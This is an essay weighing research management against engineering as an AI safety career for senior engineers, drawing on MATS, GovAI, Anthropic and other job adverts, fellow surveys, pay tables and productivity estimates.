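# Research management as an AI safety career for senior engineers

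## What a research manager in AI safety does

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Many junior researchers want to enter the field, but it has few senior people who can supervise them. Some therefore argue that an experienced engineer or manager who wants to help should consider managing researchers before trying to become one.

Most people who make this argument run training programmes or give career advice. Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, told the podcast *Into AI Safety* that the easiest gains in building the field come from seeking out people who raise the output of others. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls for more mid-career managers, partly in the expectation that someone will have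 to coordinate teams of humans and AI systems. John Teichman of MATS reached a similar view after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS recruits research managers, so its staff have an interest in promoting the job. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to look closely at the job before taking advice to apply for it.

In an AI safety fellowship, early-career researchers, called fellows, each spend a few months on a supervised project. An established researcher, the mentor, sets or guides the scientific content. The research manager helps fellows plan, carry out and finish the work, but is not the main source of its ideas.

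MATS also sorts the people the field needs into three types, which yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues described in a 2024 report based on 31 interviews. Connectors originate research agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects. According to the report, an Amplifier works either in an organisation that builds up the field, such as MATS, or as a lieutenant to someone with better research taste, meaning the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

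### A working week at MATS

Mentors spend little time on a MATS project. By default, they meet with the fellow for 30 minutes a week to discuss the fellow's research so far and what to try next. The research manager handles nearly everything else.

Cameron Holmes's *About my Job* gives the most detailed account of what "everything else" covers. Holmes, a former technical product manager in finance, managed research for MATS in London during 2025, mostly in the programme's extension phase, and warns that the main programme in Berkeley may differ.

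Holmes's main task each week is to meet with each fellow for about half an hour. Holmes asks how the work and the fellow are getting on, discusses the latest results, looks for flaws in the next experiment, and agrees goals for the coming week. They then prepare for the fellow's meeting with the mentor by working out what the fellow is unsure about and what the fellow needs from the mentor to settle it. This preparation matters because a fellow who gets half an hour of an expert's time a week can waste a good part of it on a badly framed question.

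Holmes spends about an hour per fellow on follow-up after the meeting, though the time is unevenly spread. He comments on project plans, blog posts and papers, tidies meeting notes for the mentor, helps with applications for jobs, grants and PhDs, and sorts out computing access and expenses. Some of the work is closer to pastoral care. A manager may step in when collaborators fall out or when a fellow is sleeping badly.

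That makes roughly an hour and a half per fellow per week. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager writing with Jeffrey Heninger and Avery Griffin for MATS, supposes that a manager has about six fellows, which would come to nine hours a week. This estimate is crude and leaves out work for mentors and the programme itself, but it suggests that a manager can give each project only limited attention.

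Holmes found disagreeing with fellows the hard part of the job. A manager who defers too much, or who gives a lot of support but little criticism early on, can let a fellow spend months on uninformative experiments. Griffin stresses the difficulty of working out, in half an hour, what a fellow is worried about but hasn't mentioned.

The MATS accounts differ slightly on how much research a manager needs to understand. Holmes thinks deep technical knowledge often isn't necessary, and that a manager can help by asking about priorities and uncertainties while treating the project almost as a black box. Filan, Heninger and Griffin insist that a manager needs relevant domain knowledge and research experience, and note that many of their colleagues have advanced technical degrees. Holmes's view is closer to theirs than it first appears, because when a reader asked what an applicant should check,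 Holmes answered that a broad understanding of the research landscape matters. A 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours takes the same middle position, that a manager needs some knowledge of the research but in less depth than the researchers. An engineer who has read widely but published nothing probably meets that requirement at MATS.

MATS managers also rate their own strengths by dividing 15 skill points among four areas, as in a role-playing game. Holmes put six points into people management, four into research supervision, three into project management and two into life coaching. The points don't directly measure how much time managers spend on each area. Holmes's colleagues divided their points very differently, which fits Heninger's remark that some fellows want help with technical details, others want a schedule, and others mostly want someone to talk to.

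By the time of writing, Holmes had become a senior research manager and spent less than half the week on direct research management, with half as many fellows as before. Holmes used part of the freed time to support other managers through weekly one-to-ones and a regular session on anonymised situations, to take on difficult cases they passed up, and to help with hiring and training. The rest went to internal projects, which included finding an office, drafting policies, contributing to grant applications and setting up a catering system. Holmes enjoyed these less than working with fellows but thought some of them might do more good. Anyone who takes the job to be near the research should expect to move further from it with seniority, much as engineers can be promoted away from their code.

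### The same job at other fellowships

Other programmes besides MATS also split the roles of mentor and manager. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, gives fellows on its Astra programme one weekly meeting with a senior expert and another with a research manager. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* describes a post in which managers spend 70% of their time on fellows and 30% on the programme, and do not set research directions. The Initiative advises people who mainly want to build their own research reputation to look elsewhere.

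GovAI, which studies AI governance and runs two fellowships a year in London, gives its managers a heavier workload. In its job advert *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, which closed in February 2026, managers each took around 15 fellows and met them all weekly. At Holmes's rate, that would take more than 22 hours a week. By September, GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* listed 10 to 15 fellows and about a tenth more pay. Supervisors are still mainly responsible for feedback on the work. The manager handles goals, timelines and fellows' job searches, and helps choose the fellows from nearly 20,000 applications a year.

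GovAI alone has used the title for two different jobs. *Research Manager*, an earlier GovAI listing, describes someone who supports the organisation's own researchers with onboarding, professional development and the publication process as the team grows from about 15 to more than 25.

### Managing a standing team

A team lead is responsible for a standing research or engineering team, usually for both its people and its technical direction. The lead hires people, assesses their performance and deals with the consequences of those decisions. A fellowship manager, by contrast, works with fellows who leave after a few months and who have a mentor to catch any poor advice the manager gives.

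Some employers divide this work. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic advertised for a *Team Manager, Interpretability*. It explained that its interpretability teams, which try to work out how language models function internally, need leadership in research, engineering, project management and people management. Anthropic thought this was too much for one person on a larger team, so it paired a technical lead, who set the direction, with a manager, who handled careers, recruitment and delivery. It asked for at least two years of management experience in the manager role, and listed a year of technical experience only as an advantage.

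The later version, Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, keeps the pairing but also calls for a record of leading highly technical teams and a background in machine learning or a related field. Of all the posts described here, it may be the most natural fit for an engineering manager, but it wasn't open. Anthropic was collecting expressions of interest and pointed applicants towards individual contributor jobs, which involve technical work but no management. It was still doing so when it reposted the listing in June 2026.

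In *Research Manager* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute sought a manager who would work closer to the research. The manager would line-manage complexity theorists, game theorists and machine-learning scientists, recruit more of them, and help supervise outside research that the institute funds. The institute valued experience managing strong research or engineering teams, hands-on work with language models, and a strong academic record. Holmes has since moved from MATS to become a research manager at the institute, where the balance of duties is quite different.

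The Center for AI Safety's *Research Manager* role, a San Francisco post from summer 2026, is primarily about research. The manager diagnoses failing experiments, proposes new ones, writes papers and keeps staff to their deadlines. The Center would rather train a strong researcher with no management title than hire a manager with weaker research instincts. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* role is even more focused on research. The lead sets research directions and does research personally, and the listed duties include no line management.

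### Coordinating without line management

Programme managers do much of what a fellowship manager does, but for permanent staff. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* covers two to four loosely defined projects at a time, and writes the plan, finds an owner for each task, chases decisions and books the meetings. OpenAI will take someone who can learn the field quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, advertised in August 2026, need not be a machine-learning researcher either, but the institute wants someone with their own views on what makes a good experiment.

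### Requirements and pay

In December 2025, MATS advertised *Senior Research Manager* as a separate post for people with at least three years in management and two in a technical industry. The holder would start by leading three or four managers, whose sub-team supported roughly 20 to 64 fellows. By October 2026, MATS's *Research Manager* listing offered a senior start only as a rare exception for outstanding candidates, with pay of up to $200,000 or £150,000. The ordinary post asks for two to five years of experience, and a senior engineer will usually have well over that. Managers can specialise in engineering, which involves helping fellows become better research engineers and building MATS's internal tools.

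Constellation's *Research Program Manager* is a similar post, with a clearer preference for people who have managed technical teams.

| Employer and post | Who guides the research | Experience sought | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, research manager | Mentor | 2–5 years in management, research, policy or mentoring | $130,000–180,000 or £85,000–130,000 |
| GovAI, fellowship manager | Fellow, with a supervisor | No set minimum; research experience preferred | £83,000–105,000 |
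| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, research manager | Mentor and fellow | Substantial analytical work of one's own | $100,000–145,000 |
| Constellation, research programme manager | Senior researchers | 2–5 years as a manager, preferably of technical teams | $130,000–200,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment programme manager | Alignment team | 4+ years in programme management, operations or similar | $162,000–240,000 plus equity |
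| AI Security Institute, technical programme manager | Research team, with the manager's help | A record of delivering technical programmes | £65,000–145,000 |
| AI Security Institute, alignment research manager | Chief scientist | Team management and a strong research record | £105,000–145,000 |
| Anthropic, interpretability research manager (no vacancy) | Research lead, with the manager | At least 2–5 years leading technical teams | $350,000–500,000 in the June 2026 repost |
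| Center for AI Safety, research manager | Research director, with the manager | Strong published research | $170,000–260,000 |
| OpenAI, safety technical lead | The lead | 4+ years in AI safety; has led large research efforts | $460,000–555,000 |

Pay depends partly on the employer. In 2025, Anthropic offered $210,000 to $435,000 for someone to run its own fellowship, a job that was largely recruitment, budgets and logistics. In June 2026, the nonprofit Kairos offered $130,000 to $190,000 for a *SPAR Research Manager* to support mentors and fellows. The lowest pay was at Apart Research, which advertised for part-time project managers in late 2025 at $20 to $35 an hour. Working 30 hours a week all year at the top rate would earn less than $55,000.

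But differences between employers can't explain the pay gap within OpenAI, where the best-paid alignment programme manager earns about half as much as the worst-paid safety technical lead. Both posts ask for four or more years of experience, but only the lead must have a research record and decide what the team works on. The Anthropic figures show that managers aren't badly paid if they can also follow the technical work closely.

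A senior engineer's chances of getting a research management job, and how much the job would use their engineering experience, depend on the employer. Fellowships are fairly open to engineers, who contribute mostly coaching and planning, plus some code review. Some of the other candidates have only two or three years' experience, so the engineer has to ask what another decade of engineering would add for the fellows. If Anthropic had a vacancy for an interpretability manager, the engineer would use that extra decade every day. At the Center for AI Safety, the engineer may well lose the post to a PhD student who has never managed anyone.

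## Why supervision is scarce and how much a manager adds

The argument for research management starts from a shortage of supervision, which limits how fast AI safety organisations can grow. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS suggest that organisations respond by becoming extremely selective. They can't spare anyone to train a newcomer, so they look for people who can set a research agenda and work alone from the start. They also can't risk a bad hire, so they prefer candidates who have already worked with a trusted colleague.

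More funding doesn't quickly produce more supervisors, because becoming a senior researcher takes years. People usually start as juniors under somebody good, and organisations are reluctant to offer those positions.

Money sometimes matters, though. In winter 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. Teichman also came across large organisations that had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal headcount rules.

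A research manager can ease the shortage of supervision only if someone who isn't a senior researcher can do a good part of what seniors do for juniors. MATS tried this in autumn 2023, when a staff member held compulsory weekly check-ins with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez, and sent him reports on their progress and problems. Perez thought the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

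Other mentors gained less. MATS asked mentors in the winter cohort how many extra productive hours research management had given them over ten weeks, and the median answer was four hours (the mean was 8.9). The median fellow reported about two hours a week of contact with their mentor. At that rate, one more fellow would take 20 hours of a mentor's time, far more than the manager had saved. With the half-hour weekly meeting that is now the MATS default, one more fellow would take only five. So a manager can help a mentor take on more fellows, but mainly where each fellow sees little of the mentor. That is a drawback, since MATS found that the mentors who gave alumni less value were generally inexperienced or very short of time.

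### Who reports a shortage

The 2024 MATS report has the most specific findings about managers. It drew on anonymous interviews with 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. Organisations with fewer than ten staff had little need for Amplifiers, who manage staff, projects and research, because money was short and the founders could do the managing. As organisations neared 20 staff, that need became strong. Safety teams at the largest AI companies still put Iterators first.

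MATS began by investigating the common claim that a lack of research leadership is the main thing holding AI safety back. It found this somewhat true, mostly of mid-sized organisations, and even there soft skills often mattered more than big ideas. It also judged that the wider labour market has a good supply of Amplifiers, and that organisations often succeed in hiring ones who know little about AI safety. Too few were moving into AI safety to meet demand, but that is easier to solve than a shortage of people with years of research experience. The supply of Amplifiers also means that a senior engineer who wants to manage is competing with good managers from many other industries.

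The late-2025 interviews are weaker evidence of demand for managers in particular. Teichman describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose the organisations. In his account, the scarce people are senior researchers who can mentor. He reports growing demand for Amplifiers, but technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators at the time, and a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

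In January 2026, 80,000 Hours called research management a substantial bottleneck. One reason it gave was that people who care about AI safety mostly want to be researchers themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it came from Kidd at MATS. 80,000 Hours said other leaders were telling it similar things but didn't name them.

In April 2026, a field-builder reviewed about three years of public posts on AI safety hiring and also concluded that research managers are particularly hard to find. The wording is close to that of 80,000 Hours, and Kidd commented on the draft. The field-builder warned that many of the sources were outdated or unreliable.

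This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two of the sources are MATS's own and the other two drew on MATS or its staff. The main evidence from elsewhere is BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers told BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, that they most needed people who can lead work independently. BlueDot's four examples are leads in engineering, research, communications and policy. None is a research manager, though the engineering lead has grown a team and can get a junior colleague past a tricky bug. BlueDot also has an interest in this finding, since the article ends by recommending its course.

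80,000 Hours was also less keen on the job in an older review, *Research management*, which rated the path only "sometimes recommended", for people with an especially good fit. The review was based on a self-described shallow investigation. The job it assessed also included fundraising and choosing an institute's projects, so the two verdicts aren't about quite the same work.

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hire and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. A team member cited this in a comment on the 2024 MATS report to dispute the idea that large companies always need Iterators more. One of the report's contributors replied that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would probably lower its requirements for managers. But Anthropic later raised them, and in June 2026 it had no vacancy for a manager on the team, so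 any shortage the team had in 2024 seems to have eased.

The interviews are good evidence that AI safety lacks experienced people who can supervise. The case that it lacks research managers depends heavily on Kidd, some unnamed leaders and the steady supply of job adverts. Adverts show demand, but even posts that are hard to fill can draw hundreds of applicants.

### The 18% estimate

Filan's estimate of a manager's value, written for MATS, is simple. Fellows say that, on average, research management helps them get 18% more done during the programme. If a manager has six fellows, the total gain is

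6 × 0.18 = 1.08

so a manager adds about as much as one extra fellow would. Filan offered this in a post that advertised research manager jobs, but was careful about it, calling it plausible but not obvious that the fellows' figures deserve to be taken at face value.

The caution is reasonable. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 cohort the same question, the mean answer was 14% and the median was 10%. It also asked how many extra productive hours fellows had gained from meetings with their managers over the ten-week programme. The mean was 21 hours and the median was 10, which are gains of about 5% and 2.5% if fellows worked 40 hours a week. MATS considered the two questions functionally similar, yet the mean answer to the first was nearly three times the mean answer to the second.

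Part of the gap may be real. A manager who talks a fellow out of a useless experiment makes the same number of hours more productive. But fellows can't observe what they would have done without a manager, and they may judge someone who has been kind to them for ten weeks generously. MATS could learn a lot by giving some fellows a manager a few weeks later than others and having outsiders compare their work.

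If the true gain is 5%, a manager with six fellows adds 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 of a fellow. The gain would have to be nearly 17% for the manager to add as much as one extra fellow.

The average may also hide large differences between fellows. In summer 2023, MATS offered Scholar Support, an earlier version of the job, and asked fellows how large a grant they would have wanted instead. The mean was $3,705 but the median was only $750, and one fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed that it wasn't a typo. A fellow whom Heninger managed commented under Filan's post that management had improved their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100%. If one fellow in six doubles their output and the other five gain 2%, the average gain is 18%, and most of the manager's value would come from noticing which fellow is in trouble.

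The winter cohort's answers to the grant question were less extreme. Fellows valued research management at $95,810 in total, and mentors valued it at $88,000. With six fellows per manager, the 56 fellows who answered would need about nine managers, so the two groups together valued each manager's work at roughly $20,000 over ten weeks. A manager at the bottom of MATS's current US pay range earns $25,000 in that time. The comparison is rough because many fellows were students with little money, and good safety research may be worth far more to the world than to the person who does it. Still, one would expect higher valuations if managers were multiplying everybody's output.

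All the mentors who answered thought they could have done some of the manager's work, and 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have. In those cases, the manager mainly saved the mentor's time. Only 7% of fellows thought they would have been better off with the mentor's help instead of the manager's.

ERA, a Cambridge fellowship for research on existential risks, surveyed its 2023 fellows anonymously. They rated research management highly overall, but its value varied a lot, probably with the mentor's availability, the manager's experience in the area and how much support the fellow needed. Most fellows got considerably more from discussing the substance of their research with mentors than with managers, and some complained that the managers were too junior. A majority of fellows replied, but ERA acknowledges that the unhappier ones may have been less likely to.

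MATS saw a similar pattern in its 2024 extension phase, when fellows found managers more helpful than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved. It did not give a percentage for the gain, and its two surveys had only 16 and 18 respondents.

A senior engineer would at least answer the complaint that research managers are too junior. But in the winter 2023–24 cohort, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested specifically that the manager could have more research experience.

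### What happens with 15 fellows

GovAI's managers have had around 15 fellows each. If every fellow still gained 18%, the manager would add 15 × 0.18 = 2.7 fellows' worth of work, or 0.75 with a gain of 5%. But each week, for each fellow, ERA's managers spent an hour in meetings, half an hour preparing, and up to three hours on feedback, discussion and informal chat. At the upper end, 15 fellows would take about 68 hours a week.

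*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) measures how a supervisor's effect changes with team size, though in a very different setting from AI safety research. It uses daily output records for 23,878 workers and 1,940 supervisors at a large service company. Workers changed supervisors several times a year, so the paper could compare the same person's output under different bosses, which is much better evidence than asking people how much their boss helped.

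In their model, a supervisor's effect on each worker is proportional to 1/N^θ, where N is the number of workers on the team and θ describes how supervision is shared. θ is 0 if supervision is like a lecture, where each listener gets as much however large the audience, and 1 if it is like private tutoring, where time spent with one worker is lost to the others. The total effect on the team is proportional to N × 1/N^θ, or N^(1−θ). The economists estimated θ at 0.3, so going from six people to 15 would multiply the supervisor's total effect by 2.5^0.7, or about 1.9.

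The table applies this to fellowships. Each figure is the number of extra fellows that would produce the same gain.

| Gain per fellow when a manager has six | Six fellows | 15 fellows, same gain each | 15 fellows, θ = 0.3 | 15 fellows, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.08 | 2.70 | 2.05 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Most research management happens one-to-one, so the last column is probably more accurate than the 0.3 from the service company. If so, giving a manager more fellows reduces the help each fellow gets and adds little in total.

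### Replacing another manager

Lazear and colleagues also estimated that the average boss is worth about 1.75 workers, and that a team of nine handling about 100 transactions an hour would handle 18 fewer without a boss. The resemblance to the MATS figure is a coincidence. The estimate assumes that a boss who is worse than 90% of bosses contributes as much as a worker who is better than 90% of workers. The economists considered this assumption conservative, but they couldn't observe a team with no boss.

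The estimates comparing bosses with each other are more reliable. Replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised output by more than adding a worker to a nine-person team. Replacing a middling boss with one at the 90th percentile added about six transactions an hour, when a typical worker handled about ten.

This comparison matters more than the 1.75 for someone choosing a career, because whoever takes a research management job usually takes it instead of another candidate. If research management resembles the service company, an excellent manager hired instead of a middling one adds about 0.6 of a worker's output, and a middling manager hired instead of a similar one adds nothing.

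The same adjustment reduces Filan's estimate. Suppose a senior engineer would raise fellows' output by 18% and the next candidate would raise it by 12%. With six fellows, the engineer's counterfactual value is 6 × 0.06 = 0.36 of a fellow, a third of the original figure.

Customer transactions are a poor model of research, but the bosses' role resembled a fellowship manager's in that they mostly taught and motivated people and did little hiring or assigning of tasks. About a quarter of a boss's effect on a worker remained a year after the worker had moved on. If research managers also have lasting effects, the 18% omits them, because it covers only work during the programme. MATS expects most of its impact to come from what fellows do afterwards.

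### Managers who make room for new hires

In a comment under the 2024 MATS report, one of its contributors gave a much higher estimate for standing teams, where one manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators. If the manager gets credit for half of their output, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The estimate holds only if the organisation couldn't otherwise have hired these people and can find them once it has a manager.

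Crediting the manager with half of the new hires' output avoids counting it twice, but the one-half share is an assumption rather than a measurement. It also ignores what the hires would have done elsewhere. If their next-best jobs would have been 70% as useful, making room for five to ten of them adds only 1.5 to 3 employees' worth of work, even if the manager gets all the credit.

The gain from taking the job also depends on how long the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If the organisation would have found an equally good manager three months later, taking the job brings forward three months of work. On the contributor's own figures, that is a one-off gain of between 0.6 and 1.25 years of an employee's output. The gain would be larger if the post would have stayed empty for two years, so an applicant should ask how long the employer has been looking.

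Many organisations also promote managers from within, as the contributor pointed out. Hiring an outside manager then lets a researcher keep doing research. That is worth about one employee, plus or minus the difference in how well the outside manager and the researcher would manage. The larger estimate is more believable if nobody inside can manage or wants to.

The estimate works best for an organisation of about 20 people that has money to spend and good candidates waiting, but nobody free to supervise them. It doesn't work for MATS in winter 2023–24, when adding a manager wouldn't have provided the money for more fellows. Even organisations that fit the description need few managers. According to the contributor, interviewees would typically ask for 50 Iterators and ten Amplifiers to manage them.

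Both estimates also measure a manager's value by other people's work, so the value depends on who those people are. In a fellowship, they are junior researchers who may have just finished a degree. A senior engineer who could do the work of two fellows would need to raise the output of six fellows by a third to do as much good by managing them. On a team of experienced researchers, each percentage point of added output is worth more, but those researchers may also need less help.

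## Whether a senior engineer adds more by managing or by engineering

A senior engineer who could work as either a manager or an individual contributor needs to estimate how much more they would achieve in each job than whoever would otherwise do it. The comparison can easily favor management unfairly if it credits a manager with everything the fellows gain but assumes that some other engineer would have written the code anyway.

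Suppose, as before, that six fellows each produce 18% more with the engineer as their manager and would have produced 12% more with the runner-up. By managing, the engineer adds 0.36 of an average fellow's output. Suppose also that, as an individual contributor, the engineer does the work of two fellows and the runner-up would have done the work of 1.7. The engineer then adds 0.30 of a fellow's output. All of these numbers except the 18% are invented.

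Managing wins narrowly, but it doesn't take much to reverse the result.

| Assumption | Value of managing | Value of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| The other manager would raise output by 14% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| All gains from management are a third as large | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| The management post would otherwise stay empty | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| The engineering post would otherwise stay empty | 0.36 | 2.00 |
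| Both posts would otherwise stay empty | 1.08 | 2.00 |

The engineer has to beat the other manager by five percentage points per fellow to break even. Fellows' own estimates are too inconsistent to show a difference that small.

Who else would take each post matters much more. Management is clearly the better choice if nobody else suitable would take the management post and several good engineers want the engineering one. People who believe there is a shortage of managers have roughly this situation in mind, but the engineer needs to check whether it holds for the two actual posts.

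Managing also looks better on a standing team. If the team has eight people who each do the work of two fellows, the engineer breaks even by beating the other manager by about two percentage points, because 8 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.32.

An engineer's value as a manager also depends on what the runner-up does instead. Many candidates for research management come from research, so an engineer who takes the post may free one of them to return to research, which is a gain. But the competition may be getting stronger. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026) urges researchers without a full-time job to spend three months managing at a fellowship instead of working on their own projects. Kairos and Constellation want to prepare ambitious juniors for programme management and similar work, and have set up a residency as a first step.

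### Which skills carry over

Kidd told *Into AI Safety* that Amplifiers are "plural, liminal and relational". They are plural because they do several kinds of work, such as management, communications and strategy. They are liminal because their work sits between operations and research. They can follow a technical paper but don't spend their days working directly with language models. They are relational because their results are the benefits to other people. Kidd thinks the nearest job in the technology industry is technical programme manager, and adds that someone who does that job for a software team without knowing how to code will struggle.

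This description fits many senior engineers who have run large projects. Holmes's *About my Job* lists project planning, daily stand-ups, "productivity debugging" and mock interviews among his services, and some of his colleagues review code. An engineering lead has probably done all of these.

Scoping, or cutting a vague idea down to something a fellow can finish, is especially useful. Midway through the MATS programme, fellows submit a research plan that explains which danger their work addresses and how it would help. The plan strongly influences who gets into the extension phase and the references MATS later gives. A manager who scopes well may therefore affect the fellow's career as well as the project.

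Senior engineers can also teach skills that many researchers can't. Organisations told MATS in late 2025 that candidates struggle to navigate large production codebases, to understand existing infrastructure quickly, and to judge how carefully to write code depending on whether it may last a week or several years. People mostly learn these skills by working on big systems with other engineers. Being able to teach them is the main benefit that another decade of engineering would bring to fellows.

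Hiring experience is far less useful at MATS, where mentors have the main say in choosing fellows, than on a standing team.

Research taste doesn't carry over so easily. An experienced engineer can often tell that a design will cause trouble in a year, but that skill doesn't help much in judging whether an experiment will be informative. Kidd has read a good deal about how to develop research taste and found no solid method of teaching it. He thinks the main way to develop it is to form many hypotheses, test them and see which were right. An engineer who has never done research starts with very little of that practice.

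Some habits from product engineering can do harm in research management. A research project that spends three months showing that a promising idea doesn't work may have succeeded, whereas a product project that ships nothing in that time has usually failed. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* says that poor managers focus on results and timelines, and so reward people for reporting that everything is going to plan, whether or not it is. It treats prompt, open reporting of negative results as one of the strongest signs of a healthy team. An engineering manager who asks every week whether the project is on track may soon stop hearing about failed experiments.

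### How technical a manager has to be

80,000 Hours argues that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job very well. Filan, Heninger and Griffin warn that being friendly and supportive isn't enough for a manager "without any technical background".

These claims are compatible, because someone can know enough to give useful feedback on research without being good at producing it. But in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around the start of 2026, Kidd says organisations struggle to find great people managers with the necessary research experience, because they are "trying to hit two bullseyes".

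The main disagreement is over whether a senior engineer has an advantage over an executive coach with no technical background. Kidd thinks people can pick up operations skills by joining a well-run organisation, while technical skills are harder to learn on the job. If he is right, the engineer has a real advantage. But by technical skills he means a lot of hands-on work with AI models or something like a technical degree. An engineer who has spent 15 years on payment systems may have less relevant experience than a recent machine-learning graduate. Most MATS research managers have some academic experience, many have worked in AI safety research or data science, and a few were product managers.

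How much this matters depends on the mentor. If the mentor is attentive and gives good research advice, an engineer working as a manager can concentrate on planning and code. If the mentor is rarely available, the fellow will bring research questions to the manager, and will notice if the manager can't answer them.

### How long it takes to learn the field

People disagree about how quickly an experienced outsider can learn enough about AI safety. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) suggests that mid-career professionals could reach a reasonable level with perhaps a week's reading and a weekend workshop. One commenter was sceptical, though less so for operations jobs. They thought people can learn a shallow version of the field's competing views on their own, but most need help to see the world as someone with a very different view does.

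80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review of senior management and operations jobs, also expects learning to take time. Much of the knowledge is unwritten, and busy staff are reluctant to teach it. An organisation that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years may also set priorities that make little sense to someone from an ordinary startup. Experienced applicants are sometimes baffled by an early rejection from a job that seems to fit them perfectly. The reason is often that they haven't shown they understand the organisation's priorities.

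Nobody in this dispute has measured how long it takes to learn the field. A week is probably enough to learn what the main research areas are and to run a useful planning meeting. It is very unlikely to give a manager the broad understanding that Holmes advises applicants to have, which they would need to tell a fellow that three other groups have tried the same idea, or that the result wouldn't matter even if the experiment worked.

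An engineer can start learning to manage research before leaving their job. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* recommends mentoring part-time on Algoverse's AI Research Program, where other people provide the technical expertise and much of the work resembles research management.

### Other jobs for a senior engineer

The current enthusiasm for managers follows an earlier one for engineers. In *AI safety needs great engineers*, Andy Jones (2021) wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic, his employer, and that several other organisations felt the same. Experiments on large language models had begun to need hundreds of thousands of lines of code, or more, and few people in AI safety knew how to manage that. His test for applicants was whether they could write a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library. Even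 then, only engineers who met a high standard were scarce. Commenters on his post mentioned that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had received about 500 applications for a 30-place training course.

That demand hasn't disappeared. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, an older guide, says strong software engineers could apply for research contributor jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning. It says research leads are generally more valuable, but they need research taste more than programming skill, and the vast majority have PhDs. FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* listing invites experienced software engineers who want to move into safety research. At an independent research institute like FAR.AI, an engineer can improve the technical quality of many projects while still doing technical work. The engineering leads BlueDot's hiring managers wanted also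 do some of this.

The production safety teams at large AI companies probably make the fullest use of a senior engineer's experience. They turn research ideas into systems that millions of people use, and have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS's interviews, this work needs skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and nobody can study it properly from outside. Companies mostly fill these posts with their own engineers, but they advertise some externally. For example, Anthropic has listed a London job, *Software Engineer, Safeguards Infrastructure*, building systems that detect unwanted model behaviour and prevent misuse.

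Taking an engineering job doesn't rule out managing later. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. Teams like these look for people who can soon take on management. An engineer with management experience could join as an individual contributor, learn the field and take over part of such a team within a year or two. By then, they would know the research much better than someone hired directly to manage.

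Engineers who have helped a company grow could also move into senior management or operations. 80,000 Hours reports that, in two surveys of AI safety organisations, these posts were the hardest to fill, including chief operating officers and chiefs of staff. It knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. A strong candidate might have run operations while a team grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. 80,000 Hours fully recommends this path to people it suits, a higher rating than it gave research management. But many senior engineers have never run a budget or an organisation-wide hiring process, and managing eight engineers is limited preparation for either.

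### What AI agents change

Kidd expects Amplifiers to become the people most in demand within a year or two, because AI agents are taking over more of the technical work, though he says this depends on his own predictions about AI progress. MATS's interviews offer some support, as the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who can exercise judgement and direct AI systems.

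The same interviews also strengthen the case for staying in engineering. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they could see when the generated code was badly designed and correct it. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later. Suppose agents triple the output of both the engineer in the example and the other engineering candidate, but raise fellows' output by only half. Engineering is then worth 3 × 0.30 = 0.90 and managing 1.5 × 0.36 = 0.54. For managing to match engineering, the engineer would have to beat the other manager by ten percentage points per fellow instead of five.

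Some safety research already works this way. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. In August, for *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For up to 48 hours, each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it and shared the result with the others. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the ten behaviours.

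The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that score well, and people then refine the best ones.

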